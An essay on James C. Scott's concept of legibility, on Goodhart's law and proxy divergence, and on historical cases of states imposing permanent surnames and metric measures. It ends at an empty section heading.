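# Legibility as reshaping the world to fit the measure

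## What legibility means and how a description can change what it describes

Political scientists and historians use "legibility" to mean the degree to which an outside authority can identify, count and compare people, land and goods from its own records. A countryside is legible to a tax office that can look up every field and its owner in a register instead of asking the village headman. The American political scientist James C. Scott gave the word this sense. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he described how governments came to know their subjects through permanent surnames, standard weights and measures, and land registers. He also argued that officials changed their subjects by using these tools, until society partly matched the official categories. People now have the same worry about AI systems that optimize some measure of human behaviour.

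Scott originally set out to explain why states are so often at odds with people who move around, such as nomads, vagrants, runaway slaves, and hill farmers who clear a plot and then abandon it. He concluded that governments kept trying to settle such people because settled people are easier to tax, conscript and keep from rebelling. Early modern rulers knew little about their subjects' wealth, harvests or whereabouts, and often could not tell one subject from another without a local guide, who had his own interests. Officials therefore tended either to demand too much, which provoked flight or revolt, or to leave revenue uncollected.

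Outsiders and locals need different things from a name. Scott illustrates this with a Connecticut road in his opening essay for Cato Unbound's *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an online exchange about his book hosted by the libertarian Cato Institute. People in Durham call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call the same road the Durham Road. Each name tells locals where the road goes, which is the most useful thing for them to know about it. But several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so an ambulance dispatcher who hears only that name doesn't know where to send help. On state maps the road is Route 77, a name no other road in the state shares.

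Route 77 is a small example of a state simplification, a standard category or unit that keeps only what officials need to know. Scott compared these simplifications to abridged maps. A city map that showed every pothole and bush would be nearly as big and complicated as the city, so leaving out a detail is a fault only if the user needs it. Officials make a simplification by setting a common unit (a hectare, a surname, an occupation code), assigning each case to it, and adding up the cases. The result may be a fact that nobody knew before, such as how many people have tuberculosis in each district and income group.

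On Scott's account, official facts of this sort have five features, and a census count of farms between ten and twenty hectares has all five. It is interested, since somebody wants it for a purpose such as taxation. It is also documentary, static (it holds for the day of the census) and aggregate. Finally, it is standardized, so a hectare of poor soil counts the same as a hectare of good soil. Standardizing always loses some detail. If a man works for his relatives in return for meals and the use of a field, somebody has to decide whether to count him as employed. Scott, drawing on the historian Theodore Porter, notes that even trained coders at the French statistical office classified up to 20 percent of occupations differently, a disagreement that the published table does not show.

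### From describing to reshaping

Scott argued that officials try, with varying success, to create a population with the characteristics they find easiest to monitor. German foresters in the eighteenth century went from counting trees to planting them in rows that were easy to count, and he thought administrators treated people in a comparable way.

Official descriptions changed what they described mostly through undramatic means. When a court accepts only written deeds, every landholder has a reason to hold land in a form that a deed can express. A person who wants standing in law needs a birth certificate, passport or identity card that officials will accept. Schools, clinics and police sort people by the same categories year after year, and people arrange their lives around those categories. An error in a register can have more effect, and for longer, than an unrecorded fact. A cadastral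 map, which is a survey map of land parcels tied to a register of their owners or taxpayers, may begin as a list of who owes tax and become the system of ownership once courts enforce it.

These two claims need different evidence. Official records are enough to show that officials simplify, but not that people changed to fit the records, because a register with one owner per field looks the same whether the villagers stopped sharing the field or merely gave the surveyor one name. Evidence of change has to come from outside the register. Scott also picked his cases, which range over several centuries and continents, so they can establish that reshaping has happened but are weak evidence of how often it happens.

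Scott called legibility a project "never fully realized" because agencies quarrel, surveyors make mistakes and, above all, subjects resist. Some measurement also leads people to hide what they do. During the American recession of the 1970s, some observers suspected that the official rate overstated unemployment because many people counted as jobless were working off the books to avoid tax. If they were right, the tax system had made part of the economy less legible.

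Scott thought the tools could help people as well as oppress them. Officials need them to catch an epidemic early, vaccinate a whole population or pay relief to the poor, and modern citizenship depends on them. The uniform citizenship of the French Revolution gave people equal rights, but it also made them available for Napoleon's armies. The grimmest example in Scott's book is a map that Amsterdam's statistics office drew in May 1941, under German occupation, with one dot for every ten Jewish residents. The office could draw it because Dutch population registers were exceptionally complete. The map guided the round-ups, and the occupiers eventually deported 65,000 of the city's Jews. Scott says that officials could in principle have used the same knowledge to feed them. He adds that the registers became less useful as Dutch families hid their neighbours, and the authorities had to fall back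 on local collaborators.

Scott therefore thinks the power to transform comes from the people who use a map, not from the map itself. A timber company will remake a forest to fit its map as far as its means allow, and a state can send police to enforce its own. Even then, he thought, simplification leads to catastrophe only when combined with a faith that experts can redesign society, an authoritarian government ready to force the design through, and a civil society too weak to resist. He found that combination in Soviet collectivization and in the forced resettlement of Tanzanian peasants.

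Market liberals took up the book enthusiastically, though Scott had not sought their support, and the Cato Unbound exchange is a fair sample of the argument that followed. The economist Donald Boudreaux granted that standard names destroy local knowledge, but pointed out that they help strangers deal with one another, as Social Security numbers do for American lenders. Timothy B. Lee, who studies technology policy, replied that compulsion was what set Scott's cases apart, since millions of organizations had adopted the internet's standards freely. The economist J. Bradford DeLong answered "perhaps" and "sometimes" to the idea that local arrangements protect people from the state. In the sixth century, for example, the emperor Justinian could not see what went on in his own countryside, and great landlords hired away his soldiers to bully their tenants. The political theorist Jacob Levy, an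 admirer, stressed that Scott's planners often do make society knowable enough for their purposes. Scott agreed that local custom can be oppressive, and called legibility a capacity that is neither good nor bad in itself. After Scott's death in 2024, the political scientist Henry Farrell wrote in Programmable Mutter's *High Modernism made our world* that the critique was far stronger than any alternative Scott had offered. These writers disagreed mostly about who gains from legibility, and hardly at all about whether officials had reshaped what they measured.

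### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A land-tax office counts land because it wants to tax land, but many people count one thing because they want another. What they want is the goal, and the measurable quantity they use in its place is the proxy. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth gives the examples of test scores for education, step counts for health, and citation counts for good research. Proxy and goal seldom coincide, for practical reasons. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives the example of a journal editor who would like to know whether a study will replicate before accepting it, when that information does not exist yet. The paper also observes that wherever people compete on a proxy, the proxy becomes their target.

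The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave this observation, known as Goodhart's law, its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, an article on recommender systems and EU law, includes both versions and explains that people respond to the use of the measure in ways that spoil it.

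That explanation is incomplete. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, one of which operates even if nobody responds to the measure. If a proxy M equals the goal G plus random error, and a regulator keeps only the cases where M is above some threshold, those cases score high partly because they are good and partly because the error raised their scores. If G and the error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width centred on zero, a case with M = 10 has an expected G of only 5. In the second mechanism, selection pushes a system into extreme conditions where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the third, a regulator breaks the link by intervening, as a teacher does by altering grades. In the fourth, other people exploit the measure for their own aims.

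Strathern's wording is also too absolute. A measure that becomes a target tends to stop tracking the goal, but pursuing it does not always do harm, as an example from Neth shows. Suppose that people value only happiness, x, and beauty, y, and that the value of a situation is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to combinations in which 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A planner who can measure only happiness will push x up to about 4.25 and let y drop to zero. Whether this lowers total value depends on how much beauty there was to lose. If the planner starts from x = y = 3, the total falls from 6 to about 4.25, but if the planner starts from x = y = 2, it rises from 4 to about 4.25.

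The fall from 6 to 4.25 is a case of proxy divergence, in which the proxy improves or holds steady while the goal it stands for does not. In a real case from the Vietnam War, American commanders' superiors judged progress by body counts and pacified villages, so the commanders reported inflated figures. Scott notes that these figures bore less and less relation to the facts on the ground.

### Two ways to close a gap

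When a map and the world disagree, someone can redraw the map or change the world. Suppose a county map shows a straight footpath where the real path bends around a bog. The surveyor can correct the line, or the county can send a crew to dig the path straight through. Either way, the map ends up accurate, and an inspector who compares it with the ground will find nothing wrong. But only the surveyor who corrects the line learns where people walk. If the crew digs the path instead, the match shows only that the county could change the ground to fit the map. To find out whether the path still serves walkers, someone would have to ask them or check their shoes for mud.

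An official can truthfully report that his categories fit the population better every year, whether he has improved the categories or changed the population to fit them.

People or things conform when they change in a way that makes a category or prediction true of them. In a reply to the other contributors at Cato Unbound, Scott described how Dutch officials in Batavia, on Java, classified a loose group of people as "Chinese", though they did not describe themselves that way. After about sixty years of separate courts, schools and headmen, the group had adopted the identity.

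Gaming, unlike conforming, makes a measure less accurate. People change what is measured without changing what the measure was meant to track. From the 1790s until 1917, France taxed houses by their doors and windows, as a stand-in for size, and peasants built houses with as few openings as possible, though these could still be large. The treasury could recover its money by raising the rate per opening, but by Scott's account the damage to rural health lasted more than a century. So gaming can change the world as much as conforming does, but an official who watches his revenue has some chance of noticing it.

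Concealed divergence is proxy divergence that the overseer's usual checks do not show, because the checks, the records or the judges have changed along with the proxy. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that tries to reduce over-treatment by reserving radiotherapy for the dying cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts the shortest survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but those tumours respond best to radiation. The patients who lose the treatment die sooner, as predicted, and the model separates short from long survivors as well as before.

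A hospital that monitored only accuracy would count this as a success. Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyze a simplified setting with two groups of patients and one treatment, where the new policy is to treat only the patients with good prospects. In that setting, a rise in accuracy means that the policy did harm if doctors used to treat everyone, but good if they used to treat no one. To interpret the rise, the hospital has to know what its doctors did before the model arrived.

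## Permanent surnames

Until at least the fourteenth century, most Europeans had no permanent surname. A man had a given name, and when his neighbours had to tell him apart from another man with the same name, they added his trade, his father's name, the hill he lived on or a description such as "short". The addition usually died with him, though a baker's son might keep it if he became a baker too. Elsewhere, a person might have one name in childhood and another as an adult, with further names for ritual, for joking or for talking to in-laws. Scott remarks that among such people, the answer to "What is your name?" depends on the circumstances.

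Neighbours knew which John was short, and could often tell from the name a speaker chose what his relationship was to the person he was talking about. An official from outside needed a local's help to find a man, place him in a family or work out who had inherited a field. People who wanted to avoid the tax collector had good reason to keep names as they were.

If 1,000 men share eight equally common given names, an official who knows only that he wants a William has 125 candidates (1,000 ÷ 8). If he also knows the name of William's father, and fathers' names are independent of their sons', he has about 16 (1,000 ÷ 64). Knowing the grandfather's name as well leaves about two (1,000 ÷ 512).

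Real names were much less evenly spread. Scott describes an English population in which 90 percent of men had one of six names. Suppose that a quarter of the men in each generation are called John. A collector looking for John, son of John, son of John then has about 16 candidates (1,000 ÷ 64), so three names narrow his search only as much as two did when the names were evenly spread. The names were also not independent. Many Tuscan families repeated a name in alternate generations, and if a man has his grandfather's name, the collector learns nothing new from the grandfather's name.

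Surnames taken from the father's first name also made it hard to follow a family through time. William Robertson's son might be Thomas Williamson, and Thomas's son Henry Thompson, whose name has no link to his grandfather's. A surname that passes unchanged from father to son lets a clerk who has never met the three men connect them across sixty years of tax rolls.

### From a clerk's invention to a family name

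In 1427 the government of Florence attempted a census, the *catasto*, of its subjects' wealth, residences, landholdings and ages. At that time the only Tuscans with family names were a few powerful lineages, such as the Strozzi, and a small urban elite that copied them. An ordinary man gave his name as Luigi, son of Giovanni, son of Paolo, and perhaps added his trade or a nickname. A third of households in Florence declared a second name of some kind, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside. In the poorest and most remote parts of Tuscany, family names did not become fixed until the seventeenth century.

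Scott treats this gradient as a rough measure of how far the state's power reached. But Florence was also bigger and richer than the villages around it, and people who live among strangers have their own reasons to use a second name. The percentages fit both explanations. They also come from the census, and historians often cannot tell whether anybody used a recorded surname outside the document. Ordinary people resisted the census, many local notables did not cooperate, and the work was slow and expensive. The census failed, and officials went back to the earlier tax system.

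English records also contain surnames that existed only on paper. When a man gave no second name, the clerk made one up for the tax roll. Many of the people whose "surnames" appear in fourteenth-century documents probably never knew what the clerk had written. Scott thinks an entry such as "William Carter, tailor" is one of the rare signs of a real family name, because the surname refers to a trade other than the man's own.

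English people nevertheless gained some reasons to care what the clerk wrote. A man who had to pay a tax wanted the collector to identify him correctly so that he did not pay it twice. Inheritance probably mattered more. Edward I clarified the rules of landholding and established primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, and hereditary copyhold, a tenure on manorial land. An eldest son who used his father's surname supported his claim to his father's land, which gave him a reason to keep a name that clerks had first used for their own convenience.

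Scott conjectures that English people long had two names, a local one and an official one, and that the official name prevailed as they dealt more often with courts, manors and the church. The rich and the south of England acquired permanent surnames before the poor and the north, and the Scots and Welsh acquired them later still, which is consistent with his conjecture. The inheritance of land explains why eldest sons kept their fathers' names in families with land to leave, but it explains less well why a landless labourer's younger son did the same. For him, the explanation has to rest mostly on the gradual accumulation of dealings with officials.

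### The Philippine catalogue

A Spanish governor of the Philippines tried to establish permanent surnames almost at once, a process that had taken generations in England. Narciso Clavería y Zaldúa had taken office in 1844 after a distinguished military career (Cruikshank, 2021, *Franciscan Responses to Claveria's Decree on Apellidos*). In his decree of 21 November 1849, he complained that Filipinos generally lacked surnames to distinguish them by families, and that they took their baptismal names from a small group of saints, which caused great "confusion."

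The remedy was Claveria's *Catalogo alfabetico de apellidos* (1849), a 141-page book of names. The heads of the provinces received it with the decree and a model register. The names came from words for plants, animals, minerals, places and the arts, and from Spanish personal names. According to Philstar's *Ten things to know about the Catalogo* (2023), the list also contained words from indigenous languages, and distribution began early in 1850.

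Each local official received enough names for his district, with orders to distribute them by letter. In practice, each town received a few pages of the catalogue, so everyone there got a surname beginning with the same letter. The pattern is still visible where few outsiders have moved in. In the Bikol region, which in 1849 was the single jurisdiction of Albay, the surnames begin with A at the provincial capital and continue through B and C in the towns up the coast. E to L follow along the shore of Sorsogon, M to S run inland from Daraga, and the last letters are on the island of Catanduanes.

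Clavería said surnames would help the courts and the police and let couples who wanted to marry work out how closely they were related, but his main interest was a complete list of taxpayers. Every local official was to keep a table with columns for tribute, communal labour, first name, surname, age, marital status, occupation and exemptions. A ninth column, submitted for inspection every month, would record changes. The decree's explicit aims included guaranteeing taxes and labour services and stopping unauthorized migration. Its promoters expected to spend as much as 20,000 pesos on the list and to gain 100,000 or 200,000 pesos a year from it.

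To make people use their new names, Clavería ordered schoolteachers to forbid pupils to address or even know one another by any name but the official one, and he threatened lax teachers with punishment. Very few children went to school, so a second rule probably had more effect. It barred priests, military officers and civil officials from accepting any petition, deed or application that did not use the official surnames. Documents with other names were void, so a Filipino could keep using an old name at home but not to sell a field or petition the government.

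The results fell well short of the plan. Some local officials sent in incomplete returns and others sent none. An attempted census in 1872 was a fiasco, and the government did not try again until shortly before the revolution of 1896. Scott adds that surnames such as Magsaysay and Macapagal, which are not Spanish, suggest that officials never reached part of the population. The indigenous words in the catalogue weaken that inference. Wikipedia's article *Catálogo alfabético de apellidos* also describes an exemption for families with a prohibited surname who could prove that they had used it for four generations. A non-Spanish surname today could therefore come from ancestors who either evaded the decree or complied with it.

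Even so, by the twentieth century the vast majority of Filipinos had surnames from Clavería's scheme, though adoption was slower than he had hoped. Scott attributes the spread of the names to the state's growing role in people's lives. The rule about documents plausibly contributed, since families with more official business needed the name more often, whether or not they liked it.

The scheme did lasting damage to the government's records. Clavería had foreseen that officials would need to connect the new names to the old ones, and had told them to enter each person's previous name in the register. They rarely did, so it became exceptionally difficult to trace who had owned land or paid tax on it before the change. A town's old papers became less useful as it adopted the new names more completely, and nobody could easily check the new list against them.

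### How far surnames were a state project

Scott says that permanent inherited surnames were a state project "in almost every case." The Philippine decree is a very clear example. Elite families fit this claim less well. The Strozzi used their name to mark themselves as a lineage worth belonging to, and relatives by blood and marriage adopted it to claim powerful backing. Norman aristocrats in England, without pressure from tax officials, took surnames such as Percy from their places of origin in Normandy or from their English estates.

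These families show that people could invent hereditary surnames for their own purposes, but they did not spread the practice much beyond their own class. Iceland is a helpful case because surnames there had more than two centuries to spread by fashion. Willson (2023), in *A 150-Year Debate over Surnames vs. Patronymics in Iceland*, traces the first of them to the learned elite of around 1700, some of whom had spent time in Denmark. One family made Vídalín out of the place name Víðidalur, and another made Thorlacius out of the personal name Þorlákur. Most Icelanders went on using patronymics, in which Jón's son is Jónsson and his daughter Jónsdóttir.

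Other Nordic governments passed laws requiring surnames: Denmark in 1828, Sweden in 1900, Finland in 1920 and Norway in 1923. Iceland's parliament instead banned new surnames in 1925, though families that already had one could generally keep it. By then the dispute had become tied to the independence movement and to worries about grammar. Icelandic names change their endings according to their role in the sentence, but most of the surnames did not, and purists feared that other words would stop changing too.

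Iceland therefore counts against the strongest form of Scott's claim, that a modern state must have surnames to know its people. Icelandic officials manage to keep a national registry although most of the population has no surname. In 1881 Jón Jónsson and Jón Ólafsson proposed a bill on names and warned that a mixture of surnames and patronymics would eventually lead to difficulties. They did not say which difficulties, and Willson points out that the mixture has lasted ever since. Surnames are evidently one way to tell people apart in a register, and officials can do without them if they have birth certificates, fixed addresses and an entry for every person.

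Icelandic patronymics survived partly because the state restricted surnames, and not only because people were attached to patronymics. Surnames were becoming more common before the ban, and many people ignored it. In 1961 the scholar Halldór Halldórsson ranked the loosely enforced names law, along with the ban on importing nylon stockings, as the law Icelanders broke most often. After a new law in 1991 let people take a surname to which any grandparent would have had a right, 38 people did so in the first two months and 254 by the end of 1994. The share of Icelanders with surnames rose from 3 percent in the 1980s to 6 percent two decades later, partly through immigration. *Name Law and Gender in Iceland* connects the legal monitoring of names in general with the formation and centralization of states, which fits Iceland better than a claim about surnames alone.

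Turkey is the clearest modern case of a government deliberately imposing surnames, and tax had little to do with the way it chose them. *To Call a Turk a Turk* (Szurek, 2013) describes the law that the parliament of Mustafa Kemal's republic passed in June 1934, and the regulations that followed in December. Everyone without a family name had to choose one and register it by 2 July 1936. Under the Ottomans, different communities had used different naming systems, and a man might change his name several times during his career, but the republic wanted everyone to use one system and, in principle, to keep one name for life.

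The Turkish government's regulations also required new surnames to come from the Turkish language, and they prohibited endings such as -ian and -poulos, which marked Armenians and Greeks. They banned names that meant "son of the Kurd" or "son of the Albanian" even when every word in them was Turkish. Officials had been able to learn something about a family's origins from such names, so by banning them the government put a uniform population ahead of an informative register. Besim Atalay, an official in the education department, gave registry offices a list of some 5,500 possible names, many of them words that the government's language reformers had collected in the countryside. Enforcement was milder than the regulations, and in practice Armenians and Orthodox Greeks could keep their surnames.

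Several supporters of the reform denied that the state was creating surnames. In 1933 a newspaper writer insisted that everyone in the countryside already had a family name and only the educated people of Istanbul had forgotten theirs. If that were true, the law would have recorded more names than it created. But these writers had a motive to say so, since they wanted a system borrowed from Europe to look like the recovery of an old Turkish custom. Szurek treats the story as part of the official case for the reform. The Turkish evidence is good on what the government intended, but he acknowledges that texts of this kind cannot reveal how attached people became to their new names.

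The Brazilian government tried and failed to introduce a civil register of births and deaths in 1852. Decree 798, issued in June 1851, required Brazilians to register both with a local clerk from 1 January 1852, ahead of a first national census that July. It was not a surname law. A father had seventy-two hours to report a birth. Priests needed the clerk's certificate to baptize a child, unless the child's life was in danger, and burial in a church cemetery also required one. Unrest was first reported in early January, and over the following weeks crowds of between a hundred and several thousand people gathered in at least thirty-one places, mostly in the poor north-east. They threatened priests and judges, and ambushed soldiers on their way to the town of Pau d'Alho, killing two. A Capuchin missionary persuaded the townspeople to lay down their weapons, and the government suspended the decree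 on 29 January.

*Blinded Like a State* (Loveman, 2007) explains why a register of births frightened people in Brazil so badly. A rumour had spread that it was meant to enslave free people of colour. The rumour was false, and the clerks had no instructions to record the colour of free newborns. But the authorities regularly forced poor men into the army, and corrupt local officials did sometimes sell free people into slavery. Brazil had also ended the import of slaves in 1850, which may have made the poor more uneasy about who would do the work. The register also made baptism harder. A mother might have to walk for days after giving birth and pay a fee, or else risk her child's salvation. One priest reported that his parishioners would rather let their children die pagans than give their names at the clerk's house.

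Clavería and the Brazilian ministers both made something people needed depend on the official record. The Philippine rule applied only when a person had a document to submit, which must have been rare for many villagers. The Brazilian rule affected every newborn within days, because a clerk whom people distrusted had to register the birth before the child could receive the baptism that parents believed it needed to reach heaven.

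Loveman uses the revolt to criticize Scott, who had described the premodern state as partly blind because it lacked tools such as surnames, maps and censuses. She replies that Brazil's rulers suffered more from their contempt for rural people and an exaggerated idea of their own authority, which kept them from acquiring those tools. They might, for example, have used the parish priests, whom people trusted.

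Later events support her only in part. When the government tried again in 1874, it did put priests in charge of the registers, and nobody revolted, but the law still did not establish civil registration. In 1852 the government had failed to deliver its own forms to the clerks in time, and a more tactful decree could apparently remove the opposition but not provide the administration that registration needed. Registration had no real success until after Brazil became a republic in 1889.

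The revolt was also unusual. Loveman searched widely and found no other uprising against civil registration itself. People elsewhere disliked it too, but they mostly stayed away from the registrar or misled him. That sort of resistance leaves historians much less evidence, but it may well have done more than open revolt to slow the spread of official names.

These cases support a narrower version of Scott's claim. Where whole populations acquired surnames, officials had nearly always made them necessary for something, and they succeeded only when they could keep enforcing that requirement. But families also invented surnames without government help, and at least one modern country has largely managed without them.

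### What changed outside the register

Scott's earliest case is also the one for which he claims the largest social effect. By about the fourth century BC, the Qin state in China seems to have begun giving its subjects surnames so that it could tax them, conscript them and make them work, though historians dispute the date and how many people it reached. Commoners had not had surnames before. The same policy gave the male head of each family legal authority over his wife, children and younger relatives, and made him liable for the family's taxes. On this account, the state helped to create the patrilineal family, which traces descent through fathers, among ordinary Chinese people. The surname made this new unit easy to find in a register and pass on to the next generation, but the change also depended on the authority and tax liability that the law assigned along with it.

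In Europe, taking a surname could be a condition of gaining legal rights and citizenship. Western European Jews had no tradition of fixed family names. In 1787, Austria required them to choose surnames as part of their emancipation, and officials chose for those who refused. Napoleon issued a similar decree in 1808, and Prussia made emancipation conditional on taking a surname. Many Jewish families thus acquired a hereditary name and a new legal standing together. The name also made them easier to tax and conscript.

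Icelanders came to value surnames as marks of status, which registrars had not intended. The early surnames belonged to educated and rising families, and the 1925 law stopped anyone else from adopting one, so surnames could only be inherited. Families that had one were reluctant to give it up. Since the rules loosened in 1991, some older people have taken a surname they were entitled to mainly so that their grandchildren could have it. In 1996 parliament added a new kind of middle name, hoping to satisfy the demand for surnames without weakening patronymics, but many people soon began using their middle names as surnames in daily life.

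The Philippine names have changed what people believe about their families. Philstar reports that many Filipinos still take a Spanish surname as a sign of a Spanish ancestor, when their forebears received it from a list. Others assume that they are related to people with the same surname, though the two families may be unrelated and have got the name from the same catalogue. Clavería had recommended surnames partly because they would help couples find out whether they were related.

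## Standard weights and measures

Weights and measures are a hard test of Scott's argument that official categories reshape what they describe, because weighing a sack of wheat in kilograms doesn't change the wheat in the way that a family can take on the surname a clerk gives it. If the metric system changed France, it must have changed how people bargained, kept records and were treated by the law. Many French people had also asked for a common standard, because lords used the local units to cheat them.

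### What local units recorded

The historian Heilbron counts 700 or 800 differently named measures in France around 1790 in *The Measure of Enlightenment*, and many of these varied from place to place. A pinte held 0.93 litres in Paris, 1.46 in Saint-Denis and 3.33 in Précy-sous-Thil. The aune, a measure for cloth, had at least seventeen lengths. Paris alone had three, each for a different kind of cloth.

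Much of this variety was useful to the people who lived with it. Scott, drawing on *Measures and Men* by the Polish historian Witold Kula, says that local units were usually tied to a particular task. In the part of Malaysia Scott knew best, a villager might say that the next village was three rice-cookings away, which was more useful to someone walking hilly paths than a distance in miles. A farmer who says a plot yields between four and seven baskets conveys the risk of a bad year better than if he gave a ten-year average of 5.6.

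Farmers measured land in several ways. Where land was plentiful and labour scarce, they counted the days of work a field needed, which in France were called journals. Others counted the seed it needed, which was a fair guide to its average yield because people sowed good soil more thickly. In Ireland a "farm of one cow" could graze one cow, which mattered more to a family living on milk and potatoes than the farm's area did.

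Suppose two fields cover one hectare each. One is level loam, which a man with a pair of oxen can plough in three days. The other is steep and stony and takes him six. Measured in journals, or days of ploughing, the loam field is three and the stony field is six. If the man has twelve days for ploughing before he must sow, he knows he can manage twelve journals of any land. In hectares, that could be four of loam or only two of stony ground, so he could not plan his season from the area alone.

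The area is more useful to an official in Paris. If the loam field yields 12 hectolitres of wheat and the stony field 8, he can see that the loam is 50% more productive, add up the wheat land of a whole province, and compare it with a province he has never visited. He cannot do this in journals, because a journal covers more ground where the oxen are stronger or the soil is lighter. An outsider buying land could also mistakenly pay twice as much for the stony field because it has twice as many journals. Only someone who knows both figures can tell that a day's ploughing yields 4 hectolitres on the loam and 1⅓ on the stony field.

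### The politics of the bushel

Local units also benefited whoever controlled them. Custom fixed many of the dues that peasants owed, and a lord who openly raised them risked a fight, but he could collect more grain by using a larger basket. He might also lend grain in a small basket and insist on repayment in a large one. Kula estimated that the bushel used to collect the main feudal rent in France grew by a third between 1674 and 1716.

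People also argued bitterly about how to fill the bushel. Grain poured from shoulder height packs more tightly than grain poured from the waist. A lord who insisted on heaped bushels of wheat and rye could raise his rents by 25 percent. People could dispute even a level bushel, because a round strickle (the stick for levelling off the grain) pressed more grain into the basket than a sharp-edged one.

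These increases multiply. If a peasant owed ten level bushels, and his lord enlarged the bushel by a third and then demanded heaped bushels, which held a quarter more, the peasant would hand over nearly 16.7 of the old bushels (10 × 4/3 × 5/4). Custom protected the number of bushels, which was only a proxy for the burden, so the agreed number would still be ten even though the burden had risen by two-thirds. The peasant would have had trouble proving the increase, because many lords kept the only authentic copy of their own bushel.

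More careful measurement did not necessarily help peasants. In thirteenth- and fourteenth-century Bohemia and Silesia, landlords had a legal right to re-measure land that peasants had settled at a guaranteed rent. According to Fokt and Klír's *The right of re-measurement of settlements in the Middle Ages*, landlords could use this right to raise their income without openly breaking the original contract.

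French kings wanted uniform measures partly because officials who could not compare grain prices between regions often reacted too late to a shortage, and hunger was one of the greatest threats to a government. But lords had the right to set measures in their own domains, and *The Social Life of Measures* (Vera, 2011) describes how they successfully resisted royal attempts at reform.

### From the grievances of 1789 to the law of 1840

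In 1789, communities throughout France drew up lists of grievances for the Estates General, an assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners. Heilbron reports a frequent complaint that "the nobles' measure waxes larger year by year." A petition from Brittany asked for "one king, one law, one weight, and one measure." National Geographic's *The French Revolution not only toppled a king* (2020) recounts that the republican government later promised one law, one weight and one measure. Scott notes that the lists from the clergy and nobility did not mention measures, presumably because those groups were content with them.

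Vera ranks measures among the most common subjects of complaint, especially from commoners. Demand for uniform measures was weaker in some regions, such as the Rhône department around Lyon, where Gutton, in *La difficile mise en place du système métrique*, finds that few local lists of complaints asked for them. The commoners of Beaujolais did, but the few surviving parish lists from the Lyonnais do not mention uniformity.

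Peasants who complained wanted measures that a lord could not manipulate, and many petitioners would have been happy with the king's foot. The Academy of Sciences instead defined the metre as one ten-millionth of the distance from the pole to the equator and made every division decimal. Legislators then added unfamiliar names with Greek and Latin prefixes. *Metrication in Post-revolutionary France* summarizes the historian Ken Alder's argument that much of the later resistance arose because the reform went so far beyond the uniformity people had asked for.

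The scientists had a democratic argument for decimals. The mathematician Condorcet wanted citizens to be "self-sufficient in all calculations related to their interests," since otherwise they could be neither truly equal in rights nor free. But according to Gutton, even the better-educated peasants multiplied and divided only by two, repeating the step as necessary. A foot of twelve inches divides into halves, thirds and quarters without fractions. Measuring an eighth of a metre requires understanding 0.125, and a third of a metre can't be written exactly as a finite decimal.

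A law of April 1795 fixed the names of the metric units and invited citizens to show their attachment to the Republic by using them. The government made the system compulsory from 23 September 1801. Gutton reports a survey of 39 notaries in the Rhône, nearly all of whom switched permanently to the new units within a year of that date, but 20 of them were still giving the old units alongside the new ones when their careers ended, between 1811 and 1837.

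People adopted the metre much more slowly outside official paperwork. Artisans took measurements in the old units and sat up at night converting them into metres for their contracts. The government ordered shopkeepers' toise sticks confiscated (a toise was six feet, a little under two metres) and supplied metre sticks instead, but people marked the old units on the new sticks. A decree of June 1801 for Mont-Tonnerre, a department France had annexed in the Rhineland, ordered officials to seize the marked metre sticks too.

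Napoleon compromised in 1812. His *Décret concernant l'uniformité des poids et mesures* kept the metre and kilogram as the legal standards, but an order from the interior minister let shops sell in "usual" measures with familiar names and divisions. The new toise was exactly 2 metres, the aune 1.2 metres, the boisseau (bushel) an eighth of a hectolitre and the livre (pound) 500 grams. Each was within about 4 percent of the old Paris unit. Wholesalers, officials and anyone drawing up a written contract still had to use metric units. Measuring sticks had to show both the traditional and the metric divisions, although eleven years earlier officials in Mont-Tonnerre had been told to confiscate sticks that showed both.

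The decree gave old names to metric quantities, although Invention & Technology's *The Mis-measure Of All Things* describes it as a return to the units of the Old Regime. If a customer asked for an aune of cloth, the shopkeeper had to supply 1.2 metres, whatever an aune had previously been in that town. The minister even banned folding rulers with joints placed to reproduce an old local unit. *Metrication and Mesures Usuelles*, a paper for a 2026 history of science conference, argues that the compromise was crucial to the metric system's success because it made metric quantities habitual. This is plausible, since shoppers could keep using the old names while the amounts changed.

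Heilbron's counts of building plans suggest that the habit of using metres formed slowly and unevenly. Of 40 prize-winning architectural designs from 1795 to 1803 that gave units, two used only metres, three used only toises, and 35 used both. In an 1823 collection of plans for large structures, 63 of the 76 plates used only metres. But about 30 percent of 105 plans of Paris houses published in 1843 used only toises, and the toise was most common relative to the metre in 1835–39. Designers of public works evidently changed long before private builders did. Some of the later plans may have used the two-metre toise, so they do not show exactly how long the old lengths survived.

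The restored monarchy abolished the metric system for everyday business in 1816 and left the usual measures in force. A law of July 1837 made the decimal system the only legal one from 1 January 1840, and metres soon took over on the house plans. Elsewhere the old units lasted much longer. In 1854, after some sixty years of trying to replace the old weights and measures, the Belgian government admitted in a bill, the Chambre des Représentants' *Projet de loi sur les poids et mesures*, that most transactions still used them. The historian Eugen Weber found a remote French countryside where many people did not know the metric system, let alone use it, according to MercatorNet's *From tribes to a nation*. Invention & Technology dates France's full conversion to the end of the First World War.

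The Revolution's attempt to decimalize time failed much sooner. Legislators introduced a ten-hour day in November 1793 and suspended it after 17 months. Vera notes that one of their reasons was that the police could regulate trade but not how people counted hours. An inspector could check a shopkeeper's scales and a court could reject a deed, but nobody could make a family use decimal hours. The ten-day week lasted longer, until Napoleon restored the old calendar at the start of 1806. But it disrupted work, markets and religious life, so enforcement was probably not the only difference between reforming time and reforming measures.

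### What the new units changed

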